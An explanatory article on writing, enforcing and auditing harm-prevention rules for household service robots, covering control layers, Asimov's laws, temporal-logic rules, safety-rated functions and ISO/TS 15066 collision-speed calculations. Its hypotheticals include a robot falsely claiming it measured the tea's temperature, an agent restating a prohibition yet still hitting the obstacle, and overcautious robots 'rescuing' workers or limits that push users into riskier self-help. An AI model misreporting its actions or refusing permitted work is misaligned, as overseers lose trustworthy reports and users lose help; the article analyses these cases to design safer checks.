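# Rules against harming people in service robots: writing them, enforcing them, and checking the robot's own account

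## How a service robot decides and moves, and where a harm rule can sit

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people outside industrial production: at home, in care, in shops, in public places. The category takes in a disc that vacuums a hallway and a two-legged machine that folds towels. The International Organization for Standardization has an equally broad definition, which IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) reproduces and which covers personal and professional use alike. (IFR is the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association.)

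Service robots work within reach of people who have had no training with them, so their makers give them harm rules. A harm rule is a fixed constraint that forbids the robot from causing, or sometimes from allowing, a specified kind of injury to a person. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are a famous precursor, but a real robot's rule may be as simple as a limit on how hard its arm can press. A violation is an event that breaks a harm rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but did not.

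### Where the machines are in late 2026

Most service robots in homes are still simple. Suppliers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, according to the federation's release of 30 September 2026, published in Notimérica as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Floor cleaners, lawn mowers and similar machines were by far the largest group of consumer robots in 2024, as RoboticsTomorrow's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* (2025) reported. Nearly half of the professional robots move goods. Hospitality robots are the second-largest group, and they mostly guide visitors or give information in public places. All these numbers come from a sample of suppliers (238 for 2025), and the federation warns against comparing one year's report with another's, so they are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

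Humanoids are a small part of this. The same release counts about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 cm) sold in 2025, and adds that current applications often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Sales appear to be higher in 2026. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a market research firm's figures that the supplier AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of the year, 44% of the world total. That implies about 19,000 shipped worldwide in six months, though this count and the 2025 one may not cover the same machines. PrimeBOT, another Chinese company, began delivering personal robots on 1 October at prices from about $3,000.

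Humanoid robots can still do only modest work in a home. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that the American-Norwegian company 1X takes pre-orders for its NEO at $20,000 and has said that US deliveries start in 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO will at first do only basic chores on its own. For anything else, the owner books a session with a 1X employee who steers the robot through a virtual-reality headset. 1X has blocked cooking entirely for the initial period.

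Figure, a Californian competitor, tested its Helix 2.5 software in 30 homes that the robot had never been in and reported success in 56% of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures and that the robot is not on sale. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains that a half-finished task earned nothing and that any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The 56% therefore doesn't measure safety, because a towel folded too slowly counts the same as a moment when somebody had to step in.

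### One instruction on its way to the motors

Suppose a woman tells the robot in her grandmother's flat, "Bring my grandmother her tea." *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, a Berkeley position paper (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), describes the general route of such a request. Software interprets the sensor data and keeps a record of the surroundings, and a planner proposes what to do. Controllers turn the proposal into motor commands, and the effects come back as new observations. Real robots divide the work differently, and one learned model may do several of these jobs. Figure's Helix 02 software, the predecessor of Helix 2.5, can serve as the worked example because the company has published the inputs and speeds of its layers in *Introducing Helix 02*.

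Helix 02 relies on cameras in its head and palms, fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams, and readings of its own joints. None of these measures heat. Tsai and colleagues observe that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, and steam is not always visible. The robot can therefore only guess that tea is hot, from the word "tea" or from a kettle that boiled two minutes ago. A rule that specifies a temperature cannot be checked until someone adds a temperature sensor.

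The planner is the software that decides which task step comes next. It is now often a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together. It takes the request, the camera picture and whatever the household has entered about the grandmother, for instance that her hands shake, and produces steps: walk to the kitchen, pick up the cup, carry it to the armchair, set it down. General knowledge about the world is in this layer, so the machine can connect tea with scalding, or a bottle beside the cup with somebody else's prescription, only here. A constitution, meaning a list of rules in ordinary language that a model consults when judging an instruction or plan, belongs in this layer, as do bans on whole tasks, such as 1X's block on cooking.

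The planner is also the slowest layer. Figure says only that it "reasons slowly", but an unsigned summary page, *Figure Helix*, gives 7 to 9 updates a second for the original version. At a walking speed of one metre a second, the robot covers 11 to 14 centimetres between updates. The real delay is longer, because the camera image, the computation and the movements already under way all take time. The planner's judgment is not dependable either. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra beat five trained robot policies on 42 simulated tasks, but averaged only a 22.48% success rate.

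Each step then goes to a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which is a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. (Figure uses the term for Helix as a whole; the part that does this job is its System 1.) System 1 sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, using the cameras, touch sensors, joint readings and the planner's goal. It can keep the cup level and steer around a knee if its training covered such things. A written rule is harder to apply at this stage. In Helix 02, the planner passes down the goal as numbers that the next network interprets, so a checker that reads sentences cannot check it. Tsai and colleagues add that standing rules in a VLA generally have no authority over the current request, and that putting a rule before the instruction does not change this. A harm rule in a VLA is a trained tendency, so testers can measure how often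 the robot follows it but cannot find it written in the model.

Below the VLA, the motion controller turns joint targets into motor commands. Figure's version runs 1,000 times a second on joint readings and the motion of the robot's base, with no camera input. It can keep the robot from toppling onto the grandmother, and controllers at this level can limit force. But its inputs don't let it work out that the tea is hot, or that the thing in front of the arm is a person and not a door. Figure trained this layer in simulation, and the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Anyone looking for a force limit in such a controller has to test for it or find it outside the network.

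A harm rule usually sits in the safety controller, which is separate from the robot's other layers. The controller reads a few dependable signals, such as joint speed, contact force or the distance to the nearest obstacle, and can overrule every layer above it by slowing the motors or cutting their power. It performs safety functions, which are control functions, such as a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. A function is safety-rated if engineers have built and assessed it to keep the probability of dangerous failure below a stated limit. Tsai and colleagues assume that the planner and the VLA may fail but cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and the arrangement works only if they cannot bypass it. Figure's description of Helix 02 does not mention a separate safety controller, but that is not evidence that the robot lacks one. A runtime monitor is a separate program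 that checks the running robot against a formal rule and signals a violation. It can sit beside any of the layers, but it can use only the signals connected to it.

The motors and the body come last. Weak motors, low weight and soft surfaces reduce injuries without any software. NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit for this reason, according to SMARTmania.

When a 1X employee steers NEO remotely, that person takes over most of what the planner and the VLA would have done, so rules in those layers may no longer affect what the arms do. Limits in lower layers can still hold. Human control is not obviously safer, since NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial when a person was steering it.

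### Contact, objects and omissions

The harms that a robot can do differ in how much information it takes to prevent them.

The most straightforward kind of harm is harm by contact, where the robot hits, crushes or falls on someone, as when a humanoid kicked a child in June 2026. A rule against it needs little more than speed, force and distance, which the fast layers have. Researchers have also worked on this kind of harm the most. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concern physical safety. The main themes include avoiding collisions, yielding on impact and coping with falls.

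A robot can also harm someone through an object or an act while its own touch stays gentle, for example by serving scalding tea or handing over the wrong tablet. Figure demonstrates Helix 02 picking a single pill out of a medicine box. The fingertip sensors can confirm that the hand holds a pill, but whether it is the right pill for the grandmother depends on the label, the prescription and the time of day, which only the planner has any access to.

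The difficult cases require the planner's information at the controller's speed. Suppose the robot is carrying a full cup of hot tea when a boy runs across its path. The planner is too slow to respond, so the fast layers stop the robot as if its hands were empty. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds when its software ignored the liquid; the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the software accounted for the liquid, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. That arm was fixed in place, whereas a walking robot must also keep its balance. The gentler stop takes 0.14 seconds longer, so it protects the boy from both the collision and the tea only if it starts earlier. The planner would have to send the lower layers the information that the cup is full and hot before anyone gets in the way.

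A safe state is the condition that the robot must reach when a rule is about to be broken, such as standing still or sitting down. Choosing one is harder when the robot is carrying hot tea. Standing still may be fine if the robot stops gradually, but sitting down is probably a bad idea. If the robot refuses the task halfway through, it is still holding the cup. Tsai and colleagues want the robot to secure its load first, and they count an undelivered drink as a safe outcome as long as nobody gets burned.

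A robot can also harm someone by failing to act. It might find the grandmother on the floor and carry on with the tea, or shut down with a fault so that her evening tablets never arrive. The safety controller can't prevent this, because it can cap, slow or stop a movement but can't start a useful one, and in the second case stopping causes the harm. A rule against *allowing* harm therefore has to sit in the planner, where it is subject to all the planner's mistakes. The planner's slowness matters less here, since a call for help can usually wait a few seconds.

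### Right rule, obeyed rule, true report

Anyone judging a service robot needs to know whether its rule against harming people is the right one, whether the robot obeys it, and whether the robot's report of what it did is true. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because a robot can easily pass one test and fail another.

Suppose the rule limits speed and contact force near people, and the robot obeys it. It gently places a full cup of hot tea in the grandmother's shaking hands, and she scalds herself. The robot then reports accurately that it never exceeded its limits, but the rule was wrong because it limited only speed and force. As Tsai and colleagues point out, passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied the rule as written, given the evidence available at that moment.

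So the family gets a better rule: hot drinks go on the table, never into her hands. The planner misclassifies the hot tea as lukewarm, and the robot hands it to her. She notices the steam and puts the cup down herself. Nobody is hurt, but the robot has broken a sound rule. It then reviews its camera images and correctly reports the event as a violation and a near miss.

The next day the robot sets the cup on the table. When the granddaughter asks how things went, it says it measured the temperature of the tea before serving, although it has no thermometer. This time the rule was right and the robot obeyed it, but its report was false. No harm came of it that day, but a family that believes the report may stop checking the tea.

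Each question needs different evidence. Whether the rule is right depends on how people get hurt and what risks they will accept. Whether the robot obeys it is a matter for testing and for conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker or an independent body establishes that a product meets legal requirements. Remote attestation, a hardware-produced cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running, can help show that the robot in the flat runs the same software as the one that passed.

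The robot's answer to the granddaughter is a self-report, its own account of what it did, including whether it broke a rule. Checking it requires a reference record, which is evidence that the reporting software did not write. Engineers have proposed an ethical black box for this purpose, a standard recorder of a robot's inputs, internal decisions and actions for investigators to use. Once the record exists, a tamper-evident log makes later changes to it detectable. In the tea example, the robot's parts list would be enough to check its answer.

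## Turning "do not harm people" into a rule that can be tested

The robot with the tea had to put hot drinks on the table, never into her hands. This rule was so narrow that it was easy to tell whether the robot had broken it. Most people writing a harm rule would begin with something much broader. The best-known attempt is Isaac Asimov's.

### Asimov's laws as a specification

Asimov's three laws of robotics first appeared in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to allow one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov used the laws to generate plots, most of which depend on the laws going wrong, as Clarke (1993) documents at length in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*.

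To test whether the robot in the grandmother's flat obeys the First Law, a tester must first decide what counts as harm, including whether a bruise or a fright does. In Asimov's earliest robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Without a threshold for harm, the rescue would also count as injuring her. Clarke adds that harm can be psychological, and describes a mind-reading robot that tells people whatever they want to hear because the truth would hurt them. A household robot that interpreted its rule this way would have a reason to hide its own violations.

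The words "through inaction" are worse, because they set no limit on distance, time or effort. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Weld and Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, try to turn the First Law into something a planning program could apply. They warn that a robot might refuse useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it might be able to prevent.

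The robot must also predict consequences. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, ask how a robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. A tester has to work backwards from the harm to the robot's action. If the grandmother trips over a stool an hour after the robot moved it, the tester must decide whether the robot violated the law when it moved the stool, when she fell, or not at all.

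Boden and colleagues, a mostly British group who drafted their principles in 2010, make the more basic objection that Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people, when any law should address the humans who design, sell and use them. In their version, robots are products, and designers must use processes that assure safety and security. Responsibility always lies with humans, and it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any particular robot, perhaps through a register like the one for cars. A First Law on this principle would forbid anyone to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet legal and professional standards of safety.

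That seems right about responsibility, but the maker still has to give the robot's controllers something to enforce and the tester something to look for. Boden and colleagues point to existing standards and tests for household appliances and toys. Such tests need specific requirements, so "do not harm people" has to become a set of small rules, each about one hazard.

### The parts of a harm rule

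The rule writer first states what the robot is for and who will use it. For the flat, the statement might be that the robot fetches drinks and small objects for a woman of 84 whose hands shake and whose grandchildren visit. Boddington (2016) argues in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that what people understand by safety depends on how they describe the task. Once the cup is on the table, a robot that "delivers drinks" has finished, but one that "helps her to drink" still has most of its task to do.

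The next step is to list the hazards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft second edition of the standard for such machines, already contains a list. ISO still listed the new edition as awaiting approval in mid-2026. The hazard headings include extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads, collisions, physical contact during human-robot interaction, and autonomous decisions. In the tea example, these could include a mug too hot to hold, a robot that topples with the cup, an arm that hits the boy, a gripper that pinches her fingers as she takes the mug, and a planner that mistakes hot tea for lukewarm. A companion report, ISO (2019), works through a risk assessment for a mobile servant robot, which is similar to the robot in the flat.

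The writer then settles seven things for each hazard. The table shows these for two hazards, the familiar one of a hot drink and one from a fictional accident in *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* (Winfield, 2019). In that accident, a neighbour finds a grandmother collapsed on the floor while her robot wanders about. Her legs have bruises consistent with the robot running into them, and the robot never called for help, although that was one of its functions. The table's figures are only illustrations, and nobody should copy them into a product.

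| Part of the rule | Hot drink | Person on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Who the rule protects | The grandmother | The grandmother and any visitor |
| Harm and severity | A scald that needs treatment | Lying injured without help |
| Robot's contribution | Handing over an object | Omission |
| Measurable condition | Drink above 50 °C in her hands | A person on the floor, not moving for 20 seconds |
| Time window | From each pour until a reading of 50 °C or less | Call within 60 seconds of the condition |
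| Exceptions | None | She answers that she is all right |
| Safe state | Cup on the table, gripper empty, robot standing back | Robot still, phone line open |

The measurable condition makes the rule testable. Nobody can measure a scald before it happens, so the rule's writer sets a temperature limit instead. The tester doesn't have to predict injuries, but whoever chose the temperature did, and may have got it wrong. The same tea may do more damage to old skin than to young. For some of the figures it borrows from other standards, the ISO draft requires its users to consider whether the data suit the robot's intended users, especially elderly people and children. For some hazards, there may be few figures to borrow. The first edition, ISO (2014), warned that no exhaustive, internationally recognised pain or injury limits for impacts existed when it was published. Force limits from that period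 therefore depended partly on judgment, even if they were stated precisely.

The robot's contribution needs its own entry in the table because the tester looks for different things depending on whether the robot acted or failed to act. In Winfield's story, the bruises suggest an act and the missing call is an omission, so one rule would not cover both. An omission rule also needs a trigger and a deadline, or it becomes Asimov's inaction clause again. The robot in the story should call if the grandmother "stops moving", but a woman asleep in her armchair has also stopped moving, so the table adds the condition that she is on the floor.

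A care robot that lifts people out of bed shows why the rule needs exceptions. It has to press on a body, probably harder and for longer than a sensible collision limit would permit. A rule against pressing on people would make it useless, and a general exemption for care robots would leave its patients with no protection. A better approach, suggested by ISO's separate headings for collisions and intended contact, is a second rule for lifting, with its own limits on where, how hard and how long the robot may press. Lifting mode also needs a defined start and end. If it lasts until somebody remembers to turn it off, the robot may still be using the lifting limits when it moves into the corridor.

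### A number, a formula and a sentence

The writer can now state the tea rule in three forms. All of them assume that somebody has fitted the robot with a thermometer.

The numeric version is *when the gripper opens on a cup in her hands, the drink is at 50 °C or less*. Both the granddaughter and a lawyer can read this. Checking it takonly a thermometer and a comparison, so the rule can sit in a safety controller, separate from the planner. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly plain test for robot arms working around household objects. A run counts as a collision if the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre at any point, so two testers with the same measurements must reach the same result.

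A numerical limit covers only the quantity it measures, though. Under the one-millimetre test, an arm that leans hard on a heavy pot without shifting it passes, and an arm that nudges an empty carton by two millimetres fails. The test suits obstacles, but it would be absurd as a rule about people, because a robot can hurt a person badly without moving her at all.

Nor does a single reading express order, as in "check the tea before you hand it over". Temporal logic is a notation for rules like that. It starts from statements that are either true or false at any given moment, such as *in_hands* (the cup is in the grandmother's hands). The robot's afternoon then becomes a row of moments, with each statement true or false at each one. Ordinary logic supplies "not", "and" and "if ... then". Temporal logic adds words that look along the row:

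- *always p* is true at a moment if *p* is true then and at every later moment.
- *p until q* is true at a moment if *q* is true then or at some later moment, and *p* is true at every moment before *q* first becomes true.

For the tea, let *poured* be true at any moment when the robot pours from the kettle, and let *cool* be true whenever the thermometer shows 50 °C or less. The rule is:

**always (if poured, then (not in_hands until cool))**

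In words, after every pour the cup stays out of her hands until the thermometer has shown 50 °C or less. Suppose the robot pours at moment 1. The thermometer shows 70 °C at moments 1 to 3 and 49 °C at moment 4, and the robot hands her the cup at moment 5. *Poured* is true only at moment 1, so the rule needs checking only then (an "if ... then" whose "if" part is false counts as true). From moment 1 onwards, *cool* first becomes true at moment 4, and the cup was out of her hands at moments 1, 2 and 3, so the robot obeyed the rule. If it had handed her the cup at moment 3, *in_hands* would have been true before *cool*, which would break the rule.

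As defined above, "until" requires *q* to happen eventually. If the grandmother falls asleep and the robot pours the tea away while it is still hot, there is never a cool reading, so the robot has violated the formula without endangering anyone. A weaker "until" drops this requirement and is usually the right one for prohibitions. A rule that imposes a duty must still require the action to happen, as with the call for help, which the robot must make within 60 seconds.

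Reading such a formula takes training. The granddaughter would not notice a misplaced bracket, so somebody has to translate for her, and the translation can be wrong. A runtime monitor can check the formula easily, using a single flag. It raises the flag at each pour, lowers it at each cool reading, and signals a violation if the cup is in her hands while the flag is up. Weld and Etzioni rejected temporal logic in 1994 as computationally intractable, but they were considering an agent that proves before every action that the action will do no harm, which takes far more computation than watching events as they happen. The monitor still depends on whatever decides that *in_hands* is true, probably a learned vision model, and it cannot correct that model's mistakes.

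The third version is a sentence: *do not give my grandmother a drink that could hurt her.* Anyone in the family can read it, argue about it and change it. Until recently, machines could do little with such a sentence. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall how roboticists in 2009 dismissed the idea of building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Now a vision-language model can read such sentences as a constitution and judge an instruction against them. It can do this in situations nobody listed in advance, and it can consider context. In one of their examples, grasping a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dishes.

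The drawback is that the verdict is a model's opinion. With a generated constitution, Sermanet and colleagues reached at most 84.3% agreement with the benchmark's judgments, so about one verdict in six differed. The question was whether an instruction was undesirable, which is broader than whether it would injure someone, so not all the disagreements are about danger. A very short constitution relies more on the model already being well aligned, while a long, prescriptive one held up better when the model was adversarial or compromised.

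A robot may also fail to follow a rule it has been given in words. Xu and colleagues told a coding agent, a language model that writes the robot's control program, not to touch a particular obstacle. The agent restated the prohibition but usually hit the obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra as the model, it avoided the obstacle in about 34% of runs. This rose to 91.9% when the researchers added route planning with a geometric check outside the model and a procedure for choosing how to approach each object. The obstacles were items such as mugs and milk cartons, and most of the runs were in simulation, so the percentages are weak evidence about safety around people. Still, the results suggest using sentences to state and judge rules, but enforcing the rules by other means wherever a measurement exists.

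### Three afternoons on which the rules disagree

On Monday the robot hands the grandmother tea at 48 °C. She says it is too weak and too cold. The robot tops up the cup from the kettle while she is holding it, raising the tea to 65 °C.

On Tuesday the robot leaves her tea on the table. After a while the thermometer shows 48 °C, but she has forgotten about the tea. The robot later reheats the cup in the microwave and hands it to her at 70 °C.

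On Wednesday the tea is at 45 °C when the robot hands it over, but it contains a sleeping powder prescribed for somebody else.

| | Numeric rule | Formula | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: top-up in her hands | Obeyed | Violated | Depends on the model |
| Tuesday: microwave | Violated | Obeyed | Violated, if the model knows about the microwave |
| Wednesday: wrong medicine | Obeyed | Obeyed | Violated, if the model knows about the powder |

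The numeric rule applies only when the gripper opens on a cup that is too hot, which never happened on Monday. The formula applies to every pour, so it covers the top-up. Whether the sentence applies depends on how "give" is interpreted, since she already had the cup. Models may disagree about whether this is a violation, and the same model may give different answers on different days.

On Tuesday the only pour was followed by a cool reading, which permanently satisfied the formula. Whoever wrote it had not considered that tea could be reheated in a microwave. The numeric rule works here because it applies no matter how the tea got hot.

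Both gaps are easy to close. The temperature limit can apply for as long as the cup is in her hands, instead of only when the gripper opens, and *heated* can replace *poured*. The numeric rule then becomes a temporal formula, *always (if in_hands, then cool)*, because it applies a measured limit continuously. No repair of this kind covers the Wednesday case, because a thermometer cannot detect a sleeping powder.

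It therefore makes sense for the family and the maker to agree on the sentence first, since they can all read it. An engineer then derives the number and the formula from it, and somebody runs all three on the same recorded events. When the results disagree, either the engineer's version has a gap or the model made a mistake, and a person has to check which.

### Rules that never yield and rules that do

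So far the tea rule has been absolute, and no order from the grandmother could override it. Weld and Etzioni have a precise version of this idea, together with a milder one. They write *dont-disturb(C)* for a condition *C* that the agent must never spoil. Let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's *j*-th action. The agent obeys if, for every *j*,

**if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.**

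The milder constraint, *restore(C)*, applies only to the state of the world after the last action, and it is dropped if the user's goal requires *C* to be false. "No hot drink in her hands" would be a *dont-disturb* condition. "The cupboard doors are shut" would be a *restore* condition, so the robot may open a cupboard to get a cup but should close it afterwards, unless she wanted it open.

When an action threatens a *dont-disturb* condition, their planner first tries to prevent the harmful effect or make it harmless. For instance, a program that has to free disk space can copy a file to tape before deleting it, and a robot can let the tea cool. If this fails, the planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, it refuses the request.

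Because of the words "if C is true in W₀", the robot violates nothing if the grandmother has made her own tea and is already holding a scalding cup when it comes in. A plain "always" rule would be broken from the first moment. The definition also ensures that *dont-disturb* rules can never conflict with each other, because a robot that does nothing obeys them all.

But this holds only because Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, knows everything relevant about the world and can predict exactly what its actions will do. They call weakening these assumptions the most important open problem. In a real flat, the grandmother may stumble towards the robot while it is carrying her tea. If it catches her, it may exceed its contact limit and spill the tea over her. If it stands still, she falls, which would break any rule against letting her fall.

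Somebody has to decide in advance what the robot should do then. One option is to rank the rules, so that preventing a fall comes before preventing a scald, and preventing a scald before preventing a bruise. Another is to weigh the harms. Suppose a bruise counts as 1, a scald as 20 and a broken hip as 100. Catching her carries a 90% chance of a bruise and a 5% chance of a scald, for an expected harm of 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. If standing still carries a 30% chance of a broken hip, its expected harm is 30, and the robot should catch her. If that chance is only 1%, the expected harm is 1, and the robot should let her fall. The decision changes at 1.9%, and no robot can estimate the chance of a broken hip that finely in the half-second available. As Clarke says, most of the probabilities in such calculations are judgments.

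Weighing also makes the tester's job much harder. She can judge an absolute rule from facts in the record, such as that the drink was at 70 °C and in the person's hands. To judge a weighed rule, she needs to know what else the robot could have done, how likely each outcome was, and which weights the maker chose. A maker who keeps the weights private can defend almost anything the robot does. Weighing also takes more computation. Weld and Etzioni note that a planner looking for the best plan, rather than an acceptable one, may have to examine every possible plan.

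Weighing does not prevent deadlock either. In "Runaround" the robot has a weakly worded order to fetch something from a dangerous place and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It circles the place at the distance where the two balance, until a human walks into danger and the First Law overrides both. Asimov's later robots avoid deadlock by choosing at random when two options are exactly equally bad.

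The best compromise for a service robot is probably a few absolute rules in a fixed order of priority, with only lower-level considerations weighed against each other. The robot's fast layers need access to this ranking because the planner is too slow to react to a stumble.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal in an absolute rule, and the one that looks safest can put people in more danger. Suppose the maker sets the limit at 35 °C. The robot never scalds anyone, but the grandmother, who likes her tea hot, goes back to lifting the kettle herself with shaking hands, which is more dangerous for her than before. Tsai and colleagues' view that an undelivered drink is a safe outcome is fair over one afternoon but not over a year. Xu and colleagues therefore report how often the robot finished the task, how often it avoided the obstacle, and how often it did both in the same run. A robot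 that never moved would score 100% for avoidance and 0% on the other two measures.

Users may also switch off a rule that gets in their way. Weld and Etzioni conjecture that people would find a robot that keeps trying to stop them from harming themselves "extremely annoying". Their only evidence is the reader's experience of computers that ask for confirmation before deleting a file.

In one of Asimov's stories, people at a research station have to work in gamma radiation for periods too short to do them much harm, but the robots keep "rescuing" them. The officials therefore obtain robots without the First Law's inaction clause. Clarke explains that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards somebody, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. An exception for exposures below a stated dose would have let the people work and left the rest of the First Law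 in place.

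## Enforcing limits on force, speed and distance

Limits on speed, force and distance are the most dependable harm rules a service robot has, because the safety controller can check them without information about the robot's task, such as whether it is carrying tea or folding towels. Engineers must set these limits in advance because the controller also can't detect from its signals that the person in front of the robot is, for example, 84.

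### Safety functions and what "safety-rated" demands

The simplest safety function is the protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects a hazard, such as a bumper touching someone's leg. A speed limit triggers when a joint or wheel turns too fast. A force limit triggers when the robot presses too hard, as measured by a force sensor or estimated from the motor currents. A separation function slows or stops the robot when somebody comes too close. ISO's draft standard for service robots, ISO 13482, has clauses on stopping, speed, force, object sensing, balance and keeping the robot inside its permitted area.

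Suppose the VLA mistakes the grandmother's shoulder for the back of her armchair and swings the arm towards it at 1.2 m/s. A speed limiter set to 0.25 m/s compares the arm's speed with the limit and slows the arm, whether or not the VLA has identified the object correctly. A runtime monitor can log a verdict from the same comparison. This works only if the AI cannot change the limit. If the planner can switch the robot into a lifting mode with looser limits, the planner in effect sets the limits. The switch then needs its own safeguard, such as a button that a carer holds down, and European machinery law restricts changes to safety settings in any case.

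Unlike an ordinary speed check, a safety-rated one must cope with faults in its own parts. Engineers achieve this mainly through redundancy and self-tests. Two sensors measure the same joint, two processors compare the readings with the limit, and either processor can cut the motor power. If the readings disagree, the robot stops. Self-tests check for faults, such as a power switch stuck on, that would otherwise stay hidden until somebody needed the function. The controller can open the switch for a millisecond, too briefly for the arm to react, and check that the current drops. Redundancy helps little if both sets of parts can fail for the same reason, for instance because both processors run the same faulty program.

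The engineers then estimate how often a dangerous failure could still occur. For this, ISO's draft relies on two standards for machine controls, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. Performance level d in ISO 13849 and safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2) in IEC 62061 both allow less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when somebody needed it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. One robot running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but 10,000 robots would reach that total in just over four days. The level a function needs depends on how severe the injury could be, how likely the hazard is and whether the person could avoid it.

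The safety rating covers only the mechanism that enforces the limit. A speed limiter set to 3 m/s can be safety-rated and still protect nobody, so the value of the limit needs its own justification.

### How fast may the robot be moving when it hits someone?

ISO published the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 for industrial robots in 2016. Its calculation treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reconstructs the calculation step by step.

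The robot has an effective mass *m_R* at the point of contact and moves at speed *v* towards a body part that has an effective mass *m_H* and is at rest. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness *k*. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move at the same speed. Total momentum stays the same, so this speed is *m_R v / (m_R + m_H)*. The compression and the force on the body are greatest at that moment.

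The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μ*v*², where μ combines the two masses:

**μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)**

If no energy escapes elsewhere, the difference is in the spring, and a spring pushing with force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal, with *F* as the greatest force the body part should bear, gives the permitted speed:

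**v = F / √(μk)**

Suppose a robot that weighs 30 kg, like NEO, hits the grandmother's chest with its arm. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses a common approximation in which *m_R* is half the robot's mass plus the mass of its load, or about 15 kg here. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the specification's values for the chest as an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. That limit applies when the robot pins the body part against something. For a brief blow from which the person can recoil, the specification allows at least twice as much, or 280 N.

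μ is 15 × 40 / 55, or 10.9 kg, and *k* is 25,000 N/m. √(μ*k*) is therefore about 522, and the permitted speed is 280 / 522, or 0.54 m/s. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, halving the limit for a frail person halves the speed to 0.27 m/s.

| Blow to the chest | Effective robot mass | Force limit | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, healthy adult | 15 kg | 280 N | 0.54 m/s |
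| Arm, frail person (half the force) | 15 kg | 140 N | 0.27 m/s |
| Arm, contact through 1 cm² | 15 kg | 240 N | 0.46 m/s |
| Whole robot walking, healthy adult | 30 kg | 280 N | 0.43 m/s |
| Whole robot walking, frail person | 30 kg | 140 N | 0.21 m/s |

The table has separate rows for walking because the half-mass approximation suits an arm on a fixed base, whereas most of a humanoid's mass may contribute to the impact when it walks into somebody. The 1 cm² row uses a separate pressure limit, which *Safe physical HRI* takes as 240 N on one square centimetre of chest. The permitted force falls as the contact area shrinks, and a blade has almost no contact area. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. The controller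 needs information about what the gripper is holding to select the right row.

The table also can't be used for the head. *Safe physical HRI* notes that the specification permits no collision there. The grandmother's head is at arm height when she sits, and a small boy's always is.

The robot must already be moving slowly when it touches someone. In the two-mass model, the force peaks (π/2)√(μ/k) seconds after first contact, which is 33 milliseconds here, so a robot that takes 100 milliseconds to react does so after the impact is over. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) also cites experiments in which robots that detected contact from their motor currents and then stopped reacted too slowly to reduce the first force peak much.

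Padding can allow higher speeds, presumably because it spreads the impact over a longer time. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests in which a soft skin connected to the emergency stop allowed a speed of 0.45 m/s in a clamping scenario where ISO/TS 15066 prescribes 0.13 m/s.

### Whose pain the limits describe

None of these limits formally applies to service robots. ISO restricted the specification to industrial robot systems, though it added that the principles could be useful elsewhere. It also expected the values to change in future editions, but Zanella and colleagues find them unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the current standard for industrial robot applications.

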